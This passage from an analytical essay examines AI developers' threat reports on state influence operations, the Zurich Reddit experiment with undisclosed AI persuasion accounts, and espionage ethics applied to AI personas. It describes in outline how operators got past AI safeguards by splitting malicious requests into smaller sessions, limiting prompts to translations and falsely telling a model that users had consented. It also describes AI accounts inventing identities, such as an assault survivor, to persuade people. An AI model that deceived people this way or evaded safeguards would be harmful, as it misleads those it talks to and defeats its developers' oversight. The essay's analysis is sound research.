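| Four | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Dark Clark |

Anthropic gave no rating to the ninth case, in which people wrote for Russian state media. One matching post had about 2,000 views, and other text was broadcast.

Most of the accounts reached few people. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages with little visible response, and the invented Iranian journalists' social media comments drew few likes or replies. Their articles reached more people because one outlet that ran them had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that stories placed in established media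 reached more people than fake accounts did in both operations. Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has put in category five. Some of its forged leaks and audio recordings spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

A campaign can also reach people without changing their views. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but doubts that anyone has established whether these campaigns change public opinion.

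No comparable scale exists for collection, and the Syrian operation would score nothing on this one.

### What a developer can see

AI developers can detect an influence operation before social media platforms do. Anthropic points out that a platform usually notices a campaign once its posts are circulating, but its planners may already have asked Claude for target lists and persona biographies. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Jessica Brandt, former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues for regular threat reports from AI companies for this reason. The Burke Institute agrees, because Meta removed related accounts after OpenAI shared what it knew. AI companies also receive tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through OpenAI, and the radio operation through All Eyes on Wagner, a group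 that investigates Russian mercenaries.

A developer cannot see what happens to text after it leaves its service, and what it sees before then may not be representative of the operation. OpenAI mostly did not see Dark Clark's operators write campaign material, because they mainly used ChatGPT to draft reports to their superiors. CNN described a similar case in February 2026, in which a Chinese operative used ChatGPT to keep a journal about a covert network whose content came largely from other tools. OpenAI learned a lot from both cases because the users were careless. An operator who kept the paperwork elsewhere and asked ChatGPT only for translations would have revealed much less.

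Requests from a persona used for collection are especially hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translations, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A request to translate "How is your brother?" into Syrian Arabic looks innocent unless one knows who will receive it. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes one such group that the company caught. Its members prompted in Chinese, mostly during Chinese business hours, and posed as employees of three organisations concerned with geopolitics. Their messages resembled social engineering, so the case is closer to collection than to influence.

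Operators can also split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the tasks over smaller sessions.

A developer cannot see how its model is used when the model runs on the operator's own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write much of Lakana 360, a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes dossiers on any phone number. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the finished system, which uses a local model. The Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups in the New York Times investigation used local models from the start, so no developer had conversations to search, and the public account of them comes largely from American officials.

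When an agent runs on a private computer, the platforms where it has accounts are the only companies that could notice it. But a collector's few quiet accounts give the platforms little to find.

### How companies assign blame

The companies rarely write that a government ordered an operation. OpenAI wrote that the Burke Institute accounts "very likely originated in Russia", which is a claim about location. Anthropic called the Syrian operation "government-aligned", which describes whose interests it served. The company also assessed, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific actor but saw signs of a link to Politology, an organisation reported to have succeeded the Wagner Group's influence arm. Anthropic linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to the same organisation, which gives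 some weight to both findings.

Anthropic was most confident in its attributions where operators had identified themselves. The Iranian propagandists named their institutions in conversation and put official footers on their documents, and the UAE operator's standing instructions listed senior officials as recipients. A careful intelligence service would avoid such disclosures. The reports' cautious wording is reasonable given how little a developer can verify, but it makes them hard to use for accountability, because an official can deny that a contractor was acting on instructions and nothing published would contradict him.

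Readers also cannot check most of the evidence. The companies publish account names and web addresses but not the conversations, which would expose victims as well as operators.

### STOIC and Israel's diaspora ministry

Threat reports are a fair oversight tool only if they name allied governments as readily as rivals. The best test case is a 2024 influence campaign by STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, whose fake accounts posed as Americans and pressed members of Congress to support Israel in the Gaza war. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered the campaign that May, and Meta reported on it at about the same time. According to KQED, the operators used AI to write articles and comments and to create fictional people with biographies, and Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

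Both companies named STOIC but not its customer. In June 2024 the New York Times reported, citing Israeli officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and spent about $2 million on it. The ministry denied involvement.

What looks like leniency towards an ally may reflect the companies' lack of evidence beyond the firm, since a contractor's prompts need not mention who is paying. OpenAI also disclosed less about a comparable Chinese case. In June 2026 it traced posts against American data centres to a Chinese technology company with several regional government contracts but, as CyberScoop notes, did not name the company. Anthropic blamed officials of the UAE, a close American security partner, with high confidence.

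The evidence does not show a rule of sparing allies, but allied states do have two advantages. First, OpenAI and Anthropic bar users in Russia, Iran and China, so an operator there breaks the rules by logging in and usually needs a VPN, which is itself a clue, while an Israeli firm or a British agency can open an account openly. Second, the companies are looking for particular adversaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) presents the company's work as support for "broader efforts by U.S. and allied governments", among others, to prevent abuse by adversaries.

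### The missing American agencies

In November 2022, Meta linked a network of fake accounts to people associated with the US military. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have named an American agency in any threat report since then, and none appears in the influence or surveillance cases Anthropic published in September 2026.

American agencies may have run fewer fake accounts after the Pentagon's review, or run them better. They may use local models, or use commercial models through cloud services that the developer cannot monitor. Companies that sell to the Pentagon also have a business reason not to embarrass it, though there is no evidence that any has suppressed a finding.

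The simplest explanation is that threat reports cover customers who broke the rules. If an American unit's contract with a developer allowed a persona, the unit would have broken no rules and investigators would have had nothing to report. Facebook's ban on fake accounts, by contrast, had no exception for CENTCOM.

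## The Reddit experiment and the ethics of undisclosed AI contact

Developers' threat reports contain little about the people AI personas talk to, because developers mostly see the operator's side. The best record of ordinary people talking to AI without knowing it comes from an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit. No government took part, and the researchers wanted to change opinions rather than collect intelligence, but their accounts deceived people in much the way a state's persona would.

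### What the researchers did

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta", which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that does not name the researchers, describes the experiment's design. Software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher read every reply to check that it was not harmful.

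| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These rates cover only the 478 posts that stayed online, out of 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or just under 8%. That is still well above the human rate, but by a smaller margin. The guesses about each author added one percentage point, far less than the margin of error, so the most intrusive part of the design had almost no measurable effect.

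The comparison with humans has another problem. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes instructions that barred the models from lying about facts and real events but let them invent a persona with past experiences. The result may therefore show that debaters who can make up a life story are more persuasive than those who have to stick to their own, whether they are human or AI.

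One AI account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a former surrogate mother arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, and found that 43% claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the comments and the authors checked only samples.

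The researchers wrote that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so, since the forum's rules discourage people from accusing one another of bad faith. Even so, the accounts spent four months among experienced debaters without anyone publicly questioning whether they were AI, which matters more to an intelligence service than the deltas they earned.

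Later research suggests that AI can persuade people in conversation but may struggle to shift their opinions slowly and in secret. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments with 18,978 conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, though not that it was trying to persuade them, so the result may not apply to a persona that people take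 for a friend.

### The complaint and the university's answer

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The moderators complained to the university that the team had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, profiled users without permission, and switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review. They asked for a public apology and for the university to block publication.

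The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it and disclosure would have made the study impossible. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but would not block publication, saying the study had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were "minimal". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

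Reddit then banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish. The university said that its ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

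An intelligence service could justify its approach better than the Reddit experimenters did, but it could not run a persona while warning its targets or obeying Reddit's rules. Research ethics starts from consent, which spying rules out, so a defence of state personas needs a different basis. Critics can argue that deceiving people wrongs them, that using their trust wrongs them further, and that a persona in a forum wrongs everyone there, not only its target. Writers on the ethics of intelligence have an answer to each claim, though some of the answers are harder to defend when the spy is an AI.

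### Whether deceiving a target wrongs them

One Zurich account supported its views on immigration by citing a Hispanic wife and her family's history, all of it made up. On this view, a reader who reconsidered their position because of that story was wronged, even if they never found out and lost nothing, because someone else had invented the facts they relied on. Immanuel Kant condemned espionage as an "infernal art" partly because it is deceptive.

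The most developed reply comes from the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre. In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, Fabre (2024) agrees that deception is presumptively wrong but argues that people who take part in unjustified violations of others' fundamental rights forfeit their right not to be deceived. In her example, an agent hides his identity to befriend guerrillas who are planning an attack, and passes on what he learns. The guerrillas have no grounds for complaint, because they have no right to the truth from the people they mean to kill. Fabre also requires the deception to be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. She allows spying only to thwart violations of fundamental rights, and thinks it is sometimes a duty in such cases.

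This answers the critic's objection for people who are guilty, but the objection still stands for everyone else. An agency therefore needs some idea of who is guilty before its persona contacts anyone. Fabre accepts that spies act on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. In her 2022 book, writing about bulk data, she required the initial evidence to come from open sources, but she has since also accepted a tip from an ally or an informer. The same rule would suit personas. An agency could use one to follow up a lead, but could not send fifty to talk to strangers until a lead appears.

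### Whether using trust adds a further wrong

A man who gives a false name on a forum deceives its members. If he spends two months listening to a woman's worries about her brother so that she will mention where the brother works, he also exploits her kindness. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly distinguishes using a false name from exploiting legitimate trust. The Zurich accounts were built to attract trust, and anyone who answered the invented assault survivor with a story of their own was confiding in a program.

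The British scholar Ross Bellaby treats this as a real but comparatively small harm. In *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, he lists the vital interests that intelligence work can damage as physical and psychological integrity, autonomy, liberty and privacy. His book *The Ethics of Intelligence* ranks collection methods on a "Ladder of Escalation" by the harm they do, so that an agency needs a stronger reason for each step up. The ladder has six rungs, according to *Review of The Ethics of Intelligence*, with betrayal and distrust near the bottom and death or mutilation at the top. A persona that chats for a week would sit low on the ladder, but one that becomes a lonely person's main companion should sit higher because it can damage the person's psychological integrity as well as their autonomy.

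Tony Pfaff, a US Army officer, offers a different defence, based on what people can expect. In *Bungee Jumping off the Moral Highground*, he points out that people often use one another without wronging anybody. Students use teachers, and employers use staff, in ways that come with roles those people chose or at least accepted. In a 2004 article, he and the philosopher Jeffrey Tiel applied this to spying, arguing that people who enter the world of national security and hold information that matters to it have accepted some risk that another country's spies will deceive them. A defence attaché, for example, knows that a new friend from a conference might be a spy.

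This is probably the best answer to the point about trust, because it explains why the attaché has less to complain about than the woman with the brother. But accepting it means conceding her complaint, since she took no job in national security and a persona approaches her because she is not on her guard.

A defender could appeal to what people would agree to in advance. *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* notes that criminals often accept the need for punishment without consenting to their own, and that the targets of intelligence might likewise accept a practice if they did not know whom it would harm. If so, most people would probably let an intelligence service lie to missile smugglers, and might accept some risk of being approached by mistake. They seem much less likely to accept a government persona in every bereavement group, so their answer would depend on the number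 of personas.

### Whether a persona wrongs everyone in the forum

A persona that posts in a forum lies to all its members, most of whom the service has no interest in, whereas an officer who lies to a suspect in a café deceives only that suspect. The members also lose trust as a community. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked of r/ChangeMyView, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Jaidka and Ahmed likewise suggest that research rules built around individual consent may miss harm to a community.

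In a variation on her example, Fabre considers an agent who joins an enemy commander's household and so also deceives his innocent relatives. In her book she allowed this provided that deceiving them was only a side effect of deceiving him. That condition would permit a persona that sits quietly in a forum to watch one member, but not one that befriends five members so that a sixth will accept it, because that persona is using the five.

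Lars Christie, a philosopher who commented on Fabre's book, offered a stronger defence, which she largely accepted. He argued that the relatives are latent threats rather than mere bystanders. If they discovered who the agent was, they would probably expose him, which could get him killed, so he is permitted to deceive them intentionally. Christie added that the deception is also in their interest, because it spares them from becoming a danger that the agent might have to stop by force. Fabre doubted that this second reason was paternalistic but agreed that the agent may act out of concern for them.

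Much of this defence disappears when the agent is a program. Forum members who unmask an AI persona endanger the operation but no agent's life, and nobody would ever need to hurt them to protect the agent. Protecting the operation may be reason enough if it is preventing a massacre, but it is a much weaker reason if the service merely wants to know more.

David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the academic Mark Phythian focus on institutions. They adapt the principles of just war to intelligence, requiring a justified purpose, necessity, proportionality, a reasonable prospect of success, discrimination between legitimate targets and others, and right authority. Fabre treats authority as inessential in principle, since a lone dissident may be justified in passing secrets to a democracy. She quotes Omand's reply that a proper record of authority "allows for legal and Parliamentary accountability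 for decisions". For a persona on a forum, an official would have to record how many uninvolved people it will deceive and why the target justifies deceiving them. The record would not lessen the wrong done to those people, but the members of r/ChangeMyView did not have even that protection.

### An arms broker and a student group

Suppose an intelligence service is considering two proposals. In the first, a persona would pose as a buyer and approach an arms broker. Shipping records and an ally's tip link the broker to missiles for a militia that shells towns. In the second, a persona much like Overwatch's invented activist, Heidi, would join the private chat of students who organise anti-war sit-ins, to find out whether any of them plans violence.

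Necessity depends on whether the service could learn the same thing in a less harmful way. The broker does not advertise his illegal sales, and customs records show a shipment only after it has left. The students publish the time and place of their protests because they want people to come. With no particular suspect, the service cannot say what it needs to find in their private chat, though reading it might be convenient.

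Proportionality weighs the expected benefit against the harm. Deceiving the broker in a business conversation does him little harm compared with what his missiles do, and the operation is meant to make him lose sales. With the students, the probable benefit is close to nothing, and the persona would invade the privacy of a political discussion among people who trust one another. If they found out, some would leave and others would stop speaking freely. Kalla's result suggests that the persona would not change their opinions much, but they would object to being watched even if it changed none.

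Officials can easily abuse this test by imagining a large enough threat. Pfaff makes that complaint about "minimum trespass", an older rule that spies should intrude as little as possible. He argues that because nobody can say what the minimum is, a grave enough danger permits anything. An official who imagines that the students have a bomb could justify any persona. The service has to weigh the evidence that a threat exists as well as how bad it would be, and it has no evidence that the students pose one.

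Discrimination means separating legitimate targets from everybody else. The broker is one man, though the persona may have to get past a clerk or a nephew who knows nothing. As far as anyone knows, the service should leave everyone in the student group alone. The Undercover Policing Inquiry found that British police made the mistake of targeting such people for years. Bellaby notes an objection that much domestic intelligence resembles police work more than war (*Intelligence and the just war tradition*). That objection strengthens the case for leaving the students alone, since the police normally need a suspect.

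The broker's case gets harder if he holds a licence and sells only to lawful buyers. Fabre's defence then fails, because the broker has forfeited nothing. Pfaff and Tiel's might survive, since a man who trades missiles can expect governments to take an interest in him. I think Fabre's is the better guide here, because it would be odd if a lawful job alone entitled foreign states to lie to someone. The students' case also changes if one of them asks the chat for help with explosives, because that student, but not the others, is then a target. A persona could approach him privately and ignore the others, though a program that stays in the chat will go on reading what they write.

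### What AI changes

Fabre, Bellaby and the others wrote about human spies, but most of their principles apply unchanged to AI personas. The low cost of these personas is a problem because the principles rely on somebody weighing each operation. An agency with twenty undercover officers has to choose its targets, so it tends to drop the student group even if its staff don't know the principles. If another persona costs almost nothing, the agency no longer has to choose, and only the principles would keep it from targeting the group.

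They may not be enough, because they mostly assess one operation at a time. Ten thousand brief conversations might each fall on the lowest rung of Bellaby's ladder and together leave people unable to trust strangers online. The harm to r/ChangeMyView came from about 33 accounts run by one research team. To judge proportionality properly, an intelligence service would have to consider the combined effect of all its personas and those of its allies before approving another, even leaving aside how rival states would respond.

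Human review does not solve this. A researcher read each of the Zurich team's 1,783 comments, an easy load of about fifteen a day over four months, but the comment in which the AI posed as an assault survivor was still posted.

Omand separates building the capacity to spy from using it, and Fabre agrees that a duty to spy implies a duty to build the capacity beforehand. A satellite can be built without deceiving anyone, but a persona needs a past before a target will believe in it, and its operators can create one only by presenting the persona to people as real. S2T may have been preparing its synthetic accounts in this way. Building a stock of such personas would wrong people who have nothing to do with any investigation, before anyone had decided to investigate.

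AI also removes some of the worst features of undercover work. No officer risks being shot if an AI persona's cover fails, and a program cannot start a sexual relationship with a target, as some British officers did. If Fabre is right that spying is sometimes a duty, AI also removes one excuse for neglecting it, because a government that will not risk an officer's life to stop a massacre could still use a persona. In the case of the arms broker, this is a strong argument for using AI.

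The safety extends only to the government's side. Fabre observes that a commander might punish his relatives for betrayal if he learns that they had suspected the agent. A clerk who chatted with the persona about his employer's shipments runs a similar risk, and no officer is nearby to notice that he is frightened or to get him out. Handlers of human agents have that duty in Britain, partly because the agent can ask for help, but the clerk doesn't know that he is an agent.

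An undercover officer can also refuse an order, or complain about it afterwards. A language model may refuse too, as Claude did with some of the Syrian operator's requests, but it has only its instructions to judge by. In their prompt for profiling users, the Zurich researchers told the model, falsely, that the users had "provided informed consent", and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The model had no way to ask the users whether they had consented.

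## The CIA vaccination ruse and the erosion of norms

The Reddit experiment did most of its harm inside one forum, but a false identity can also hurt people who never encountered it if its exposure makes others distrust everyone in the same line of work. The best measurement of that damage comes from Pakistan, where the CIA used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The drive was intelligence collection but involved no AI.

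### The drive in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA learned that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, a city in northern Pakistan. It watched the compound by satellite and from a nearby house, but wanted proof before sending soldiers into an allied country. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes the CIA's plan to have health workers get DNA from the children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston that year.

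The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers. They did not know the CIA was involved, and the Pakistani health authorities had not agreed to the vaccination drive. In March 2011 the team began vaccinating children in a poor neighbourhood against hepatitis B. A few weeks later it moved to Bilal Town, the rich suburb where bin Laden's compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American special forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. A Pakistani court later sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison.

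A senior US official defended the drive as "an actual vaccination campaign conducted by real medical professionals", according to *Regions*, a round-up of health news. The vaccine seems to have been genuine, but a full course normally takes three doses over about six months, and the team left the first neighbourhood within weeks. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the ploy "a grave manipulation of the medical act".

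### What happened to vaccination

The Pakistani Taliban had long preached that polio drops were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. After the CIA ruse became public in July 2011, they also had a real case to point to. In June 2012 they issued a religious ruling that cited Afridi by name as proof that polio workers could be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated how much this reduced vaccination, using a government household survey with records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 in 115 districts. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card. Parents who vaccinate against polio mostly do so in the child's first three months. Children born after July 2011 were therefore fully exposed to the news, while most parents of children born early that year had already decided. To estimate how receptive each district was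 to the Taliban, the economists used the 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the group.

They then compared the change between older and younger children across districts. A general decline in vaccination would also have appeared in districts with few Islamist voters, and a long-standing lower rate in Islamist districts would also have appeared among the older children. The comparison removes both, leaving the extra fall in Islamist districts after the news broke.

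For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support in a district, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points. The shares vaccinated against measles and with the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine each fell by 5.4 points. These were declines of 12% to 20% from the average rates. In districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, vaccination fell by 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th. Each additional standard deviation was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, which roughly doubled the average, though case counts were available for only four years.

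Parents' decisions, rather than problems at clinics, seem to have caused the decline in vaccination. Records show no difference in how often polio drives reached the more Islamist districts and other districts. Polio and diphtheria vaccination rates fell about three percentage points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the drops sterilised girls. Families in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal medical worker, so the distrust spread beyond vaccines.

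The study cannot separate the effect of the ruse from the effect of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Mainstream media covered the story well, yet vaccination fell most where fewer people relied on those media, and where more people got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban. This pattern suggests that propaganda about the CIA's ruse did much of the damage, though Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann treat it as only suggestive because the survey on news habits dates from 2013.

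The estimates may also be too low for the country as a whole. They would not capture a loss of trust that was equal in every district, and the survey left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban were strongest. Only 25% of residents there trusted vaccinators, compared with 61% in low-conflict areas, according to survey data in *Eradicating polio in Pakistan*. It is unclear how much of that gap existed before 2011.

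The effect faded somewhat for children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators began around then to involve local religious leaders and carry pro-vaccine rulings on their phones.

### Attacks on health workers

The link between the ruse and the killing of vaccinators is harder to establish. Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, counted 362 attacks connected with polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024 that killed 359 people. Pakistan had 69% of the deaths and injuries. They found that violence there rose substantially after the ruse and peaked worldwide in 2014, but they did not try to isolate the ruse's effect.

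Militants were hostile to vaccination well before 2011. *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio* reports that they banned it in part of north-western Pakistan in 2007 and assassinated the head of the campaign in one tribal district. In Nigeria, several northern states had stopped polio vaccination in 2003 over the same sterilisation rumour, without any such ruse. American drone strikes were another grievance. *The Final Push for Polio Eradication*, written soon after the attacks began to spread, lists suspicion of spying and the wish to terrorise people as possible motives, but notes that nobody knew precisely.

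In emails from May 2014 that have since been released, a CIA spokesperson told the New York Times that attacks on aid workers in Pakistan had begun years before the raid. This is true, and a fair response to anyone who blames the agency for all the deaths, but it doesn't undermine the vaccination estimates, which compare the same districts before and after news of the ruse broke.

### The pledge

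In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama asking him to end such operations. KCUR (2014) reports that they compared the ruse to the CIA's early infiltration of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, and argued that both practices had to stop to protect volunteers and preserve access to vulnerable people.

John Brennan, the CIA's director, changed the policy that August. The deans learned of it only in May 2014, in a letter from Obama's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *White House Pledges End to Phony Vaccination Programs* quotes the promise that the CIA would make "no operational use" of vaccination programmes or their workers. The CIA would also not seek or exploit DNA gathered through such programmes. The policy applies worldwide and protects foreigners as well as Americans,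 which few American intelligence rules do.

Brennan's promise is also narrow. It covers only the CIA, so it does not bind the Pentagon, and a later director could withdraw it. It mentions vaccination but not other medical work. The US military did not break the promise in 2020 when it used fake accounts to discredit China's vaccine. The CIA probably would not break it either by questioning people online through an invented nurse, since that would use no vaccination programme or vaccination worker.

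Eckenwiler, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Counterterrorism policies and practices*, welcomed the pledge but saw no evidence that security advisers consider how their methods affect public health. It is unknown whether the pledge restored any trust, and vaccination had begun to recover among children born almost two years before the pledge became public. The CIA's spokesperson said that publicising the policy was meant to dispel the "canard" that foreign vaccination programmes are spy operations, although one in Abbottabad had been.

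### Journalists as agents

In 1996, Congress also restricted the use of journalism as cover. Section 3324 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it US policy that intelligence agencies may not use a journalist as an agent or asset to collect intelligence. The policy covers anyone with a contract or press credentials from an American news organisation, and anyone a foreign government officially recognises as representing one.

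The president or the head of US intelligence can waive the rule for an individual if they determine in writing that "the overriding national security interest" requires it. The intelligence committees of both houses of Congress must be told of any waiver. Journalists who know they are dealing with an intelligence agency may also cooperate voluntarily.

The waiver was the contested part. The CIA had used American reporters until the mid-1970s, when congressional investigations led it to stop in all but exceptional cases. In 1996 its director, John Deutch, told senators that he was reluctant to use reporters but had to keep the option in case of an extreme threat to the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Use of Journalists for Intelligence Purposes* (2024), journalists at the same hearing replied that any exception could cast suspicion on everyone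 working abroad as a reporter, aid worker or member of the clergy.

Deutch and the journalists both had a point. Deutch was thinking about the rare case in which a reporter might stop a catastrophe. The journalists feared that even one possible exception would give police in a hostile country a reason to arrest them. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the waiver gives foreign governments a pretext to detain American reporters.

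The statute stops agencies from recruiting real journalists, with those exceptions, but does not address inventing one. An AI persona that claims to write for a newspaper has no contract or credentials, so it falls outside the definition. In 2007 an FBI agent posed online as an Associated Press journalist to get a teenager suspected of making bomb threats to open a link that revealed his location. No real reporter was involved, but the news agency objected for much the same reason as the witnesses in 1996, because its reporters need people to believe that they are reporters.

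### Three separate claims about erosion

People who say that state-run AI personas erode norms may mean that rivals will copy the practice, or cite it to excuse their own personas. They may mean that a government that warns against deepfakes loses credibility when it commissions them. Or they may mean that ordinary people will stop trusting strangers, officials or whole professions online. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

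### Whether rivals copy or cite the practice

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told The Intercept that JSOC's 2024 request "will only embolden other militaries or adversaries to do the same".

There is decent evidence that rivals cite American conduct. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony to a congressional commission, reports that Chinese military researchers frequently recount exposed American operations and often use their fear of such operations to justify China's own. A 2022 article urged the Chinese military to "have the courage to use social bots" against Western attacks on China's reputation.

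The evidence that rivals copy the United States is weaker. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at RAND, thinks the Chinese military's interest in online deception comes fundamentally from a wish to protect the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the Arab Spring sharpened it. Li Bicheng, a researcher with military ties, was designing a system for such deception by 2016, eight years before JSOC's request. He could have read about CENTCOM's persona software, which the press had reported in 2011, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony contains no sign that Li got the idea there. China would very probably have built such systems without the American example.

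All of that concerns influence operations, as does OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students and clerks. In intelligence collection, a Chinese agent approached Kevin Mallory over LinkedIn years before JSOC's request. China, Russia and Iran hardly need an American precedent to use such methods.

The claim is more plausible for governments that are still undecided. A ministry in a middle-sized democracy may well ask whether its allies do this, and a supplier with an American customer can say that they do. American purchases also pay for products the supplier then sells elsewhere. This is a guess about how procurement works, and testing it would require records of what officials said when they chose to buy.

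### Whether the warnings lose credibility

*Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, a joint warning issued in September 2023 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists "fake online accounts used in social engineering attempts" among the threats to government bodies and defence companies. Thirteen months later The Intercept published a request for invented people with selfie videos. The request came from JSOC, which, like the NSA, is part of the Defense Department.

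The Intercept concluded that the United States pursues the techniques it condemns in its rivals. Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University who sat on a State Department advisory board, told the site that much of the government needs the public to believe it is truthful, while other parts have the job of deceiving people. He thought it reasonable to worry that the country would look hypocritical.

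The 2023 warning is weak evidence for that charge. It is mostly practical advice on verifying callers and spotting fakes. It also says synthetic media has "both positive and malicious purposes", and it found limited evidence that states were using sophisticated deepfakes. People don't expect a government that tells companies to guard against spies to stop employing its own.

In January 2024 the State Department announced an international framework against foreign information manipulation, which it said authoritarian governments use to "shred the fabric of free and democratic societies". That moral condemnation is hard to reconcile with the fake accounts CENTCOM ran and the deepfakes Special Operations Command wanted for influence operations. It applies less clearly to JSOC's request, because the framework concerns manipulating opinion and JSOC's stated purpose was gathering information. People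 who see the headline will probably not draw that distinction, though.

It is unclear whether hypocrisy harms the United States. Even John Tramazzo, the Army lawyer who defended wartime deepfakes for the Modern War Institute, thought that using them in peacetime would damage American credibility too much. Rivals do accuse the United States of hypocrisy. When Meta took down a Chinese network of fake accounts in 2023, China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the findings and asked the company to avoid "double standards", according to The Jerusalem Post. But Beijing would probably have said something similar whatever the Pentagon had done. An ally declining to join an American statement on deepfakes and citing American hypocrisy would be better evidence, but no such case seems to be public.

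### Whether people stop trusting

The Pakistani study provides evidence on this point. The exposure of a single operation in one city led parents in distant districts to refuse vaccines from health workers who had no part in it. The number of false vaccinators hardly mattered, because people could no longer rule out that the vaccinator at their door was also an impostor.

The Pakistan case may not transfer well to AI personas. Unlike strangers on a forum, vaccinators are a recognisable profession with a shared reputation, and most people online already expect some strangers to be fake. One more government persona among the fraudsters and advertising bots may change little. The damage in Pakistan also depended on a hostile group ready to exploit the news and an audience that already half believed the rumour.

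Those conditions exist online for some roles. Reporters writing to possible sources, human rights researchers and crisis line volunteers all depend on strangers believing they are who they say they are. A government that arrests dissidents would readily tell them that the sympathetic researcher is an American program. It could make such claims without evidence, as the Taliban did for years, but an exposed case would make them much more convincing.

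Byman also wondered whether parts of the American public would become more suspicious of information from their own government. The concern is reasonable, but American trust in government was low long before anyone proposed AI personas, and separating out their effect would be very difficult.

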